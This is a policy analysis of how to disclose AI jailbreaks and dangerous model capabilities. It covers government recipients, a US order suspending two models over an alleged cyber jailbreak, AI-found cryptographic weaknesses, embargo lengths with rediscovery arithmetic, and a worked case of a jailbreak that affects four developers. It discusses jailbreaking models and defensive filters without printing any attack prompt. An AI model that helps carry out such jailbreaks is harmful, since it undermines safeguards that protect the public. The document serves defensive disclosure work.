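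Defenders of the EU act can reply that attackers already know about an exploited flaw, so reporting it gives away much less. The final text also lets the national team delay passing a report to other countries for security reasons, including an ongoing coordinated disclosure. This is a fairly good answer for Europe, but not for a law like China's, which covers flaws that no attacker has found. A government collection of jailbreaks for open-weight models would be especially worth stealing, because the prompts would keep working on old copies.

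### Government AI institutes as recipients

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, tests advanced models for the US government, and the AI Security Institute does the same for the UK government. Both are natural recipients for a jailbreak report because they employ people who can understand it, and neither is a regulator.

Their public terms reveal little about confidentiality. When the US institute announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, it said it would get access to major new models before and after release and give the companies feedback on safety improvements, but it did not say who else in government could see the results. The UK institute has said that it keeps details of its test methods private and withholds sensitive material when it publishes. The two institutes also agreed in 2024 to work together,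 but *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O’Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) noted that it was not yet clear what they could legally share.

The institutes can handle a private report well. In 2025, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. But that case did not involve a report from an outside researcher, and the quick fix left little time for anything to go wrong. An outside researcher should assume that an institute may share a weapons-related finding with intelligence agencies unless it promises in writing not to, and perhaps even if it does.

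### A reporting system for dangerous capabilities

O'Brien and colleagues' paper is the most detailed proposal for reporting what a model can do, rather than what is broken in it. It covers "dual-use" capabilities, which can serve both attack and defence, such as helping non-experts make weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control. The proposal draws on interviews with 66 experts and adapts coordinated disclosure into a five-step process.

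1. A finder discovers the capability. The finder may be the developer, an evaluator it has hired, an independent researcher or a government tester.
2. The finder tells the developer and a coordinator, preferably an office in the US government set up by Congress.
3. The coordinator judges how serious the report is and what kind of risk it describes. It collects only the information it needs for this.
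4. The coordinator passes the report to the agency that leads on that risk. For cyberattacks, this would be the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). For a serious finding, the coordinator also convenes a working group.
5. The defenders act. Besides government agencies, they include AI developers, companies that rent out computing power, and firms that make DNA to order and can refuse suspicious requests.

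In the paper's invented example, a developer finds partway through training that its model has become very good at breaking into critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA. CISA confirms the result and escalates it to the National Security Council, while the developer tightens security around the model. Federal agencies then use the model to find flaws in infrastructure so that operators can patch them. A year later, a hostile country has a similar model, but its attacks achieve little.

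Patching is the weak point in this example. Linux distributions missed the fix for Copy Fail for four weeks because nobody had told them it was urgent, and a water company with old equipment may need years. The example still shows why secrecy can be useful without a fix for the model, since the repairs are being made to the vulnerable systems.

O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the coordinator would need about 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, most of them from five to ten companies. They suggest it could be housed in CISA, the US AI institute, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau or the Energy Department. A single office would save finders from working out whom to tell, while specialist agencies would still handle the defense.

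They also list reasons people don't report. Companies fear that the government will leak their trade secrets. Employees and evaluators may have signed NDAs. A finder can also get into legal trouble by checking a result. If a model works out classified information about nuclear weapons, receiving the answer might be a crime, and confirming that a model can design an illegal drug might require someone to make it. Vague definitions may also lead companies to report everything to be safe, or to keep quiet about cases that legal protections might not cover.

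O'Brien and colleagues want the coordinator to be impartial and very secure, and they accept that a body outside government could do the job. Impartiality is hard for a government office, because other agencies would like to use the capabilities reported to it. An outside body seems the better choice for jailbreaks, which developers have to block. The case for a government office is stronger for dangerous capabilities, because agencies must do so much of the work.

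The US has adopted only parts of this. In 2024, an executive order required developers to report some test results to the Commerce Department, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and Congress does not seem to have created the coordinator. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to regularly send the state summaries of how they assess such risks from models they use internally. Developers also report voluntarily. According to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, at least three told the NSA and CAISI during 2026 about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics relevant to encryption. But companies mostly choose what to report, and no single office is responsible for getting each warning to everyone who could act on it.

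### What an embargo can achieve without a patch

When a patch can't remove a dangerous capability, an embargo has to give defenders time to prepare in other ways. O'Brien and colleagues argue that defenders have this time only while attackers don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. Secrecy helps with the first, and good security around the model helps with the second. Neither condition lasts once other developers train equally strong models.

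Agencies can use the embargo period to harden likely targets, for example by having infrastructure operators repair their systems or asking DNA makers to screen orders better. This part of the embargo can end once the most exposed targets have their defences in place, but somebody has to decide in advance which targets those are.

In the meantime, developers can limit who uses the model, turn off particular functions, delay its release or withdraw it. These measures take effect quickly and are reversible, but they don't protect anyone from a stolen copy or another company's model.

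The slowest option is to change a standard that everyone relies on. Encryption is the clearest example, because a mathematical weakness in an encryption method affects every product that uses it, and they all need a different method. Secrecy also can't protect data that an attacker has already copied. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to unlock later.

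The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a simple rule for this problem. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the years needed to replace the encryption, and z the years until someone can break it. Some data is in danger if:

x + y > z

Suppose medical records must stay private for ten years, a hospital needs four years to replace its encryption, and an attacker will be able to break the old encryption in eight. Records sent today are already at risk, because the attacker can collect them now and read them two years before they stop needing protection. Replacing the encryption in one year wouldn't protect today's records, but the attacker could collect only one year of vulnerable records instead of four. Keeping an attack method secret may delay the attacker, but it doesn't speed up the replacement, and it can slow it down if the people responsible don't know that they should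 hurry.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On June 12, 2026, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered it to cut off foreign nationals' access to that model and to Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic said in a statement that the order applied to foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States" (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order by letter. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the reason as an alleged narrow jailbreak that helped with cyberattacks.

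Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied with the order. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government did not order a general shutdown. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so it may have kept some of the company's engineers away from the model they were supposed to fix. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

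Anthropic disputed that verbal evidence of a jailbreak justified recalling a model in commercial use, according to WinBuzzer's *U.S. Order Forces Anthropic to Suspend Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The government's best argument is that a developer can turn a hosted model back on, but nobody can undo a serious cyberattack. That could justify a short suspension while experts test the claim. But a jailbreak alone can't be enough, because the UK institute had reported six months earlier that it could jailbreak every leading model it tested, and the government would have to suspend them all. The government needs evidence of how much the jailbreak helps an attacker, and the Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework was a later attempt to measure this.

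The suspension also affects incentives to report the next jailbreak. A developer that expects to lose its product for weeks has a reason to keep officials out of an embargo, and a rival could use an exaggerated report to hurt a competitor. A written report that experts can check, with a date for the fix, makes a hasty suspension order less likely but can't rule one out.

### The December 2026 cryptography findings

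While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies told the US government first. In a joint statement on December 5, they said they had done so promptly and had consulted it closely on what to publish and when (Anthropic, 2026). They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

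Anthropic had been much more open in July, when it published attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that those attacks did not affect any system in use. The December weaknesses affected cryptography already in use, and the only complete fix was to move to new "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and are designed to resist future quantum computers.

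| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Summer onward | AI companies and the government discuss the progress privately |
| November 30 | Anthropic publishes separate research on a theoretical attack on post-quantum methods |
| December 2 | The NSA urges faster encryption upgrades; US agencies reveal that AI companies have disclosed discoveries |
| December 3 | Britain confirms the discovery; bitcoin falls almost 14% before recovering part of the loss |
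| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI issue their joint statement |

VandeHei reports that the secret held for months. The companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because officials feared that China could steal it. It is unclear whether all of the companies paused. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, adds that the NSA wanted any further research confined to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. Neither the NSA nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied that request.

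The public warning was confusing. On December 2 the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office jointly said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their upgrades. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA's guidance listed encryption methods to find and remove, including some widely used to protect websites. Both messages can be true, because replacing encryption takes so long that people must start well before an attack is practical. But Anthropic's unrelated paper had come out two days earlier, and many readers couldn't tell which discovery the agencies meant.

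On December 3, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, concerned algorithms in use and was separate from Anthropic's paper. He said his agency had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. Britain kept its end-of-2030 deadline for upgrading the highest-priority systems, while Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own upgrades forward to the first half of 2027.

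How Britain found out matters for future embargoes. The companies told the US government first, which let it influence which other governments found out and when. That may be reasonable for a finding that intelligence agencies could exploit, but it is much less satisfactory for a country that is not a close US ally and whose banks use the same encryption.

Investors reacted before the companies made their own statement. Bitcoin, which relies on cryptography to prove who owns each coin, was trading at about $54,265 on December 3, still down more than 8% after a partial recovery, according to The Korea Times' *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026). By December 5 it had dropped below $41,000, about half its price a month earlier, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026). The bank Standard Chartered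 halved its 2027 bitcoin forecast, warning that bitcoin's decentralized governance could slow an upgrade. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply.

Other economic news was moving markets that week, so the warning may not explain the whole fall. Even so, anyone who knew about the warning in advance could have made a lot of money by trading on it. There is no public evidence that anyone did, but an embargo on a finding like this should forbid participants from doing so.

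Soghoian criticizes the secrecy because the public had only scraps of information while the experts who knew more had, as he understands it, promised to keep quiet. He fears that panic will produce a rushed upgrade that breaks important systems. The companies can answer that naming an algorithm would show other researchers, including hostile ones, where to look, and that the remedy is the same whichever algorithm is weak. These are strong reasons to withhold the attack method but weaker reasons to withhold the algorithm's name for long, because a bank with thousands of systems can't replace them all at once and needs to know which to do first. The NSA's list of methods to remove helps somewhat, although the agency wrote it mainly for government networks.

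The companies and agencies could have avoided some of the confusion by preparing one public notice before December 2. It could have distinguished the secret findings from Anthropic's paper, included instructions for ordinary users, and given a date for the next update without revealing anything about the attack.

### Which governments hear about the worked case

The invented worked case needs less secrecy between governments than the cryptography findings do, because a state gains little from a jailbreak that helps amateurs. But it does need government help with the downloaded copies of D's model. A, B and C are American companies, and D is based in an EU country.

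CERT/CC tells governments in stages, starting only after all four developers have the method, so that any official who calls a developer reaches someone already working on a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearing house would tell governments and developers at the same time.

| Recipient | When | What it receives | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI and the UK institute | Start of the second week | A written summary without the prompt | Find weapons specialists and alert the right agencies |
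| Two government weapons specialists | Second week | The model's answers, which they read at A's office | Judge the danger and suggest other defences |
| The EU's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models | Start of the second week | The same summary | Help D reach companies that use its model |
| The government of the host with a legal duty to report | Publication day | A general description | Warn users in its country |
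| Other governments | Publication day, or earlier if a defence needs them | The public notice, or what that defence requires | Warn users or join the defence |

The summary covers the kind of help the models gave, the number of developers affected, the specialist's opinion of the redacted excerpts and the expected dates of the fixes. It gives a single range of success rates for all four models, so it doesn't single out one company's product for suspension over a weakness that three others share. A regulator can still ask each developer for its own figure.

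No agency gets the prompt, because none of them needs it to act. If a developer later wants an institute to test its filter, CERT/CC can admit named testers on the same terms as the independent evaluator. The summary is labeled TLP:AMBER+STRICT, and CERT/CC asks each institute to notify it before passing the summary to another agency. An institute may be unable to promise that, which is another reason to leave the prompt out of the summary.

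The two specialists agree with the researcher's specialist about the danger. They also notice that the instructions require equipment that only a few suppliers sell. Their government asks those suppliers to check new customers more carefully, without telling them about the jailbreak. This makes the instructions harder to use, even for someone who has D's old model and the prompt.

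## How long to keep it secret, and when secrecy stops being worth it

In the second week of the worked case, the people who know about the method have estimates of when the fixes will be ready, but they haven't agreed on an end date for the embargo. Each extra day gives the developers and the companies that host D's model more time to prepare, but it also gives outsiders more time to find the method independently, which security researchers call rediscovery.

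An embargo is usually most valuable in its early days. Publishing before a fix exists would leave every user exposed, so it makes sense to accept some risk while the developers finish one. Once every recipient has its defences in place, waiting another day protects nobody, though an outsider is as likely to find the weakness that day as on any other. The participants have to choose the publication date before they know how long the fix will take or who else is looking for the weakness.

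### How long software embargoes last

Linux-distros, the private list for Linux distributions, allows embargoes of at most 14 days. Its administrator, Solar Designer, wrote in *(linux-)distros list use statistics* (2017) that longer embargoes "shouldn't be happening". The list publishes how long each embargo lasted, so readers can compare this year's figures (Openwall, 2026) with Openwall's figures for 2025.

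| | All of 2025 | January to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 79 | 139 |
| Average embargo | 6.95 days | 8.62 days |
| Median embargo | 6.99 days | 6.73 days |
| Longest embargo | 20.16 days | 57.65 days |

The number of reports per month has roughly doubled, but the median embargo length has barely changed. A few long embargoes raised the average. In the longest, the reporter had asked for 90 days of secrecy about supposed flaws in software that starts Linux computers, and the report eventually appeared in public under the heading "AI slop". Nine of the 139 embargoes lasted more than 15 days, so the limit is sometimes exceeded, but in two of those nine, someone posted about the problem elsewhere within the first 11 days.

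These figures understate how long the flaws stayed secret, because many projects write the fix before they contact the list. The list's embargo period starts with the first message, whether or not a fix exists. The Linux kernel team starts counting when it has a fix, according to the kernel documentation's *Security bugs*. It then delays the release only to coordinate testing and large rollouts, for at most 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases. So two groups can both describe an embargo as "seven days" when one of them has known about the flaw for two months.

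The customary limit from first report to publication is 90 days. OpenStack, a widely used collection of cloud software, followed that limit in April 2026. Anthropic applies the same limit to flaws its models find in other people's software, if it reports them before the end of 2026.

### Anthropic's shorter deadlines and OpenAI's open-ended policy

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (November 16, 2026) changed four time periods for flaws that the company reports on or after January 1, 2027.

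| | Old period | New period |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of critical and high-severity flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
| Publication of other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Wait before taking an unanswered report to a coordinator | 30 days | 15 days |
| Wait between a patch and the full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |

Anthropic's first reason is that AI models can now help write fixes, so repairs need not take as long as they used to. Its second is that different models increasingly find the same bugs, so a flaw is less likely to stay private for three months. The company reports more rediscovery as models improve, but gives no rate.

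Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* makes exceptions to its deadlines. Maintainers who are making progress may get 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is 7 days, with 7 more if the maintainer is working on a fix. Anthropic will negotiate a separate timetable for flaws in critical infrastructure or in a technical standard, because such fixes can take longer than 45 days. When the same flaw affects many projects, Anthropic aims to give every maintainer the information and support they need before anything becomes public. Of these cases, the last is the most similar to a jailbreak that works on several developers' models.

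Anthropic's figures support its point about rediscovery better than its point about faster repairs. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source maintainers and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Many of the reports were recent and some may have been false alarms, so the 12% somewhat understates maintainers' progress. But some serious flaws were still unpublished more than 90 days after Anthropic reported them, and the company is giving those maintainers another 30 days. A volunteer who couldn't fix a flaw in 90 days may not fix it in another 30, even with the suggested patches that Anthropic tries to include. If the deadline passes without a patch, publishing the flaw at least warns users that they are exposed, but it also informs attackers.

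OpenAI took nearly the opposite approach. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) states, "We do not commit to strict publication timelines." The company usually publishes only with the consent of the vendor or maintainer. It may publish without consent if there is credible evidence of attacks, if the recipient can't be reached or isn't acting diligently, if the law requires it, or if publication is essential to protect someone. It may also tell bodies such as CISA privately.

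An open-ended policy gives overloaded maintainers more time, but it puts little pressure on slow ones, since OpenAI decides what counts as "appropriate diligence". It also doesn't meet CERT/CC's principle that an embargo needs an unambiguous end date. Both companies' policies cover only flaws in other people's software, so neither sets a deadline for fixing jailbreaks in the company's own models.

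### The arithmetic of rediscovery

Suppose there is the same small chance, r, each day that an outsider finds the weakness. The chance that nobody has found it after T days is (1 − r)^T, which for small values of r is very close to:

e^(−rT)

The table uses two invented rates, one for a flaw few people could find and one for a flaw many people are likely to find with the same tools.

| Daily chance of rediscovery | Still secret after 7 days | After 14 days | After 30 days | After 90 days |
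|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 99% | 97% | 91% |
| 2% | 87% | 76% | 55% | 17% |

If an outsider has a 0.1% chance each day of finding the weakness independently, a 90-day embargo is fairly safe. If the chance is 2%, an outsider is more likely than not to have found it after 35 days, and most 90-day embargoes would end up protecting something an outsider already knew. Leaks by recipients add to this risk.

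The linux-distros records allow a rough check against real cases. Four of the 139 embargoes ended much earlier than planned. One was for Dirty Frag, a flaw that let ordinary users take control of machines running any major Linux distribution. That embargo was planned for five days but lasted four hours. The 139 embargoes add up to about 1,200 days, so about one ended early per 300 days of secrecy, or 0.33% a day. At that rate, 95% of embargoes would survive 14 days and 74% would survive 90. The real rate of rediscovery could be higher or lower, because the count includes leaks as well as rediscoveries, and it leaves out every case in which an attacker found the flaw and said nothing.

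Even a high rate doesn't mean that maintainers should publish before they have a fix. If a fix takes ten days and the rate is 2%, keeping quiet carries an 18% chance that an outsider finds the flaw first. Publishing on the first day makes it certain that outsiders know. The calculation changes only if secrecy slows the repair. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that volunteers working in the open could fix a flaw in 3 days, but a small group working in private would need 20. On the open route, everyone knows about the unfixed flaw for 3 days. On the private route, the average time that at least one outsider knows about it before the fix is:

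T − (1 − e^(−rT)) / r

With T at 20 days and r at 2%, this comes to 3.5 days, about the same as on the open route. With r at 0.1%, it falls to 0.2 days, so secrecy is clearly better. Average exposure grows roughly with the square of the private repair time, so halving that time to 10 days would cut the 3.5 days to less than one. The comparison slightly understates the benefit of secrecy, because an outsider who finds the flaw may be another honest researcher, whereas every attacker who reads a public announcement learns of it.

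### The dispute over flaws found with AI

In April 2026, maintainers began arguing about whether embargoes were still worthwhile by this calculation. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates security reports for OpenStack, was receiving a large number of them from people using large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, posted to the public oss-security list, Stanley (2026) admitted being tempted to assume that others could easily find the same flaws and to stop working on them in secret.

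Several people thought Stanley should do so. In the same thread, Bachmeyer (2026) argued that maintainers should refuse embargoes for such flaws and fix them quickly in public, because "you do not know who else may have used the same tool". Months earlier, the kernel developer Willy Tarreau had predicted the end of embargoes. Tarreau (2026) wrote that "embargoes now play against security" because users stay exposed for as long as the maintainers wait. Tarreau also pointed out that attackers don't need the strongest model, since they can run a small one many times. Tarreau now releases fixes promptly and leaves unnecessary details out of the accompanying public notes.

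On a kernel mailing list a week later, Linus Torvalds proposed a flat rule that any security bug found by AI is public. Tarreau thought this "only 99.9% true", because someone who had put a lot of work into guiding the model might have found something nobody else would. But most reporters wrongly believed they had done something exceptional, as the number of duplicates showed.

The kernel developers then wrote most of Torvalds's rule into their documentation. Anyone who used AI assistance to find a bug "must treat it as public". Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use* reports that the text arrived with Linux 7.1. Reporters should still withhold the reproducer, the code that triggers the bug, and offer it to maintainers privately. The developers no longer try to hide that such a flaw exists, but they keep the most dangerous part of the report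 confidential, which is also a sensible way to treat a jailbreak.

Other people defended embargoes. Stanley passed on a colleague's point that LLM services are slow and expensive, so saying that somebody else could find a flaw with the same model only means that somebody with enough time and money could find any flaw. On the kernel list, another participant objected that immediate disclosure draws a large audience to a bug that few people, if any, knew about. Fox (2026), writing for Red Hat in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, holds that disclosure still needs a human process based on trust, however fast AI is. Trust keeps the people inside an embargo quiet, but it doesn't stop an outsider from finding the same flaw with the same model.

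Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, made a better argument for coordination. LLMs also make it easier to turn a patch into an attack, so it matters more than before that everyone installs the fix at about the same time. How much it matters depends on the software. Some engineers spend their careers planning OpenStack upgrades, while a desktop computer updates its document viewer without the user noticing. Bagnall doubted that both kinds of project needed the same process.

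Making reports public can also discourage people from sending them. ROI AI (2026), a vendor that uses LLMs to look for flaws, complained that OpenStack had made one of its serious reports public, and said it would not have sent the report if it had known this would happen. The vendor also described using LLMs to search public bug reports and code reviews for security details that engineers had carelessly revealed, a method attackers could also use.

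Practice has changed less than the argument might suggest. Stanley continued to advise colleagues to avoid embargoes unless they were necessary, which still allows some embargoes. One contributor named the makers of BIND and Unbound, two programs that run the internet's address system, among the projects moving towards openness. But in October 2026 both still gave linux-distros one to three days' notice of flaws in their software. Kernel flaws also still went to the list under embargo, usually for four or five days.

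### How often people find the same flaw

The maintainers' reports of duplicates are fairly consistent. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at Red Hat, saw independent groups report the same flaw during the embargo. Kroah-Hartman saw kernel developers receive duplicates within the few days it takes to merge a fix, and Tarreau counted up to three reports of one problem in two days. Bagnall says perhaps a third of Samba's valid security bugs are reported more than once.

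Bagnall gave no time span, so turning the fraction into a daily rate means assuming one. If a third of the flaws had a second finder within 30 days, r would be about 1.4% a day; if within 90 days, about 0.45%. Both are well above the 0.1% at which a 90-day embargo is comfortable. But Samba and the kernel are popular targets, and an obscure program probably has far fewer people looking for the same flaws.

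The evidence on the other side is weaker, because it rests on about a dozen reports from a company that sells this kind of work. ROI AI had sent the reports to OpenStack, and nobody had called any of them invalid or a duplicate, so the company thought people were overclaiming. Bachmeyer replied that many projects no longer answer bad reports at all.

The public ledger of flaws found by Anthropic's models provides a more useful check. About five months after Project Glasswing began, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found that only 2 of 2,736 entries were marked as duplicates. But maintainers had already patched another 18 before Anthropic reported them, and only 202 were marked as fixed at that point. VulnCheck, the security company where Garrity works, had earlier described an OpenSSL flaw that the company AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic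 reported it. The duplicate label therefore misses much of the overlap. The ledger was also months behind the discoveries, which gave other people plenty of time to find the same flaws first.

Rediscovery doesn't always lead to an attack. CyberScoop reports that Garrity counted 1,061 flaws attributed to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of 2026, and that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. That matched the rate for all flaws. This is somewhat reassuring, but many of those flaws may have escaped attack because someone fixed them quickly, and the strongest bug-finding models were in use for only part of that period.

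Torvalds is probably right about flaws that a standard tool finds in popular code with little guidance, such as the PHP flaw that two companies found independently. But "found with AI" is too broad a category for a general rule, because almost everyone now uses AI somewhere in their work. A coordinator would do better to ask how much effort the search took and how many other people have a reason to run the same search.

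The same test works for jailbreaks, but attackers don't need to rediscover a given prompt if another one gets them the same help. Even a long embargo on one prompt would protect very little on a poorly defended model, where Timm and colleagues could find a universal jailbreak for $58.

Developers that host their own models can also look for rediscovery in a way that software maintainers can't. After writing a filter for the method, they can run it over any past requests they have kept to see whether anyone else has tried it. A match would be strong evidence that the secret is out. Finding no match is weaker evidence that it has held, because ninety days of logs without one rule out only rediscovery rates above about 3% a day, and the logs don't cover copies of an open-weight model that people run themselves.

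### How fast developers close jailbreaks

There is little public evidence on how long jailbreaks take to fix. OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent in one day, but the problems were ordinary security flaws, not jailbreaks. CERT/CC's April 2025 notice gives no dates for vendors' changes. The public jailbreak that still worked on DeepSeek's next model shows only that some known methods keep working for a long time.

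The UK institute found that its testers needed much longer than before to jailbreak some models. That reflects the general strength of newer safeguards, but it doesn't show how quickly a developer will block a specific method once an outsider reports it.

Without better data, the type of fix is the most reasonable basis for a deadline. The periods proposed below are based on software practice, and coordinators should revise them when developers publish actual repair times.

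| Type of fix | When the clock starts | Proposed limit | Reason to extend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input or output filter on a hosted model | The developer receives the method | 7 days | The filter blocks too many legitimate requests; 7 more days |
| Retraining a hosted model | The developer receives the method | 30 days, with a filter in the meantime | The new model fails its tests; 14 more days |
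| Open weights | The developer receives the method | 30 days to warn and equip the companies that run the model | A host with many users needs more time; 7 more days |

The limit should be shortest when the fix is a filter, because the developer can install it for every user at once. The developer needs most of the week for testing, because a hasty filter for a chemical weapons jailbreak might also block chemistry students' questions. A filter may also block the exact prompt but miss a reworded one, so the tests should include variations.

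Retraining takes longer than adding a filter, since the developer has to prepare examples, train the model and check that it hasn't become worse at other things. Extending the embargo until that work is finished would be a mistake. If a filter already stops the method, the developer can retrain after the public learns of the weakness, provided nobody publishes the prompt. If no filter works, the developer can restrict the affected function until the new model is ready.

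Extending an embargo doesn't fix the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The deadline therefore has to depend on how long other defenders need, such as the time it takes hosts to install a filter. Waiting longer for the old copies to disappear would mean an indefinite embargo, which CERT/CC rules out. CERT/CC's principles allow participants to publish when an embargo ends but don't require it, so the embargo on the existence of the weakness can end on a fixed date while the researcher and the developers agree separately to withhold the prompt and set a date for reviewing that decision.

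A dangerous capability doesn't fit the table because the defences against it are outside the model and may take years to put in place, as with new encryption. Here the participants could schedule a public warning within weeks and withhold the technical details until a milestone is reached, such as the most exposed systems finishing their upgrades.

### The deadline in the worked case

In the invented worked example, the participants disagree at first about how long the embargo should last. The researcher wants to publish after 14 days. A asks for 90 days because it plans to retrain its model. D also wants 90 days, so that its next release, with stronger safeguards, can come out on the same day as the news.

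CERT/CC guesses that the rediscovery rate is 1% a day. The method's components are public, which makes rediscovery easier, but the researcher needed weeks of manual work to combine them. At that rate, the method has a 76% chance of staying undiscovered for 28 days and a 41% chance for 90. CERT/CC asks each developer what it would do after day 28. A would retrain a model that its filter already protects, and D would prepare a release that wouldn't protect the old copies. Neither is a good enough reason to wait, so CERT/CC proposes ending the embargo 28 days after the first report, and the others accept.

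| Day | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 1 | The researcher sends the first report |
| 7 | All four developers have the method |
| 14 | A, B and C have filters in place; D has a filter ready for hosts |
| 21 | Five of the companies that host D's model receive the filter |
| 28 | The embargo ends |

Fourteen days would have been enough for A, B and C, but the hosts would have had no time to install anything. The third week is for testing the filters against reworded prompts and fixing any problems the tests find. The specialists' government also contacts the equipment suppliers during that week.

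CERT/CC allows the four developers one seven-day extension between them. A developer that wants it must ask by day 20, before the hosts receive the filter, and provide its test results and a new date. If each developer could get its own extension, the four could ask in turn and delay publication by four weeks.

The agreement also allows the 28-day embargo to be shortened. On day 12, B runs its draft filter over 90 days of old requests and finds no sign of the method. If a later search finds one, or if CERT/CC receives the same method from somebody else, the embargo ends within seven days and the hosts get the filter immediately. D can't search requests on other people's computers, so the participants will have no warning if the first outsider to find the method is using a downloaded copy.

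## Keeping AI tools from leaking the secret

The 28-day embargo in the worked case binds a short list of named people. Most of them use AI tools at work, such as an assistant that searches their email, another that writes up their meetings, and perhaps a coding agent (a model that can open files and run programs with little supervision). Any of these tools may send the report to a company that has made no promise to CERT/CC, which adds another recipient that could leak it.

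### Where AI touches a report

Some of this use is deliberate. On the public oss-security list, Walton (2026) quoted Anthropic's advice that defenders use models to judge incoming reports, remove duplicates, write the steps for reproducing a flaw and draft patches. Other tools, such as a meeting assistant that joins every call, are already running when an embargoed report arrives and can receive its contents without anyone deciding to share them.

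| Step | What the AI tool usually receives | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | The whole report, with the proof of concept | The whole report to check a flaw; a description to spot duplicates |
| Translation | The whole report | The description, without the prompt or exploit |
| Summaries for managers | The email thread | The severity, the deadline and the staff required |
| Meeting notes | Everything anyone says | Nothing; a person can write down the decisions |
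| Writing a patch or filter | The report, the code and often other files on the same computer | The affected code and a test case |
| Drafting the advisory | Details the company will publish and details it will withhold | Only the details it will publish |

Sending less text is the easiest precaution at most of these steps, but it protects less than it used to. Schneier (2026) reports in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* that an AI agent can sometimes find a software flaw from just a rumour of it, so even a meeting title that names the affected component may reveal too much.

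### What the provider keeps, and who reads it

When Jeremy Stanley of OpenStack opened the oss-security discussion about AI and embargoes, one worry was that companies train on users' prompts, so another user might extract embargoed details from a later model. Nobody seems to have documented this happening to an embargoed report.

The terms depend on the type of account. Dahlman (2026) wrote in the same discussion that most providers collect non-enterprise users' data for training unless they opt out. Colleagues told Stanley that some enterprise contracts promise the model won't learn from a customer's prompts, or that anything it learns will stay with that customer. Stanley wasn't sure providers were competent enough to keep those promises.

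A stricter option is zero data retention, where a provider doesn't routinely store prompts and replies after processing them, but even this can fail. In November 2026, the Chinese developer MiniMax disclosed that its security monitoring had copied web addresses from some requests, including ones marked for zero retention, and had opened some of those addresses. According to anoni.net's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), MiniMax deleted the stored addresses and found no sign that prompts or replies had reached third parties.

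Other people can also read the text while the provider has it. The best evidence comes from *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), which describes work by the security company Dragos, where Moore is chief research officer. From July to November 2026, Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained its own planted secrets, such as a web link found nowhere else or a working key to an empty cloud account. If anyone opened the link or tried the key, Dragos knew which prompt they had read.

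Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that attackers were stealing prompts from three hosting companies, none of which knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred keys. Those keys came from only about one in 10,000 of all the prompts in the study, but that average understates the risk to anyone who used that company in those periods.

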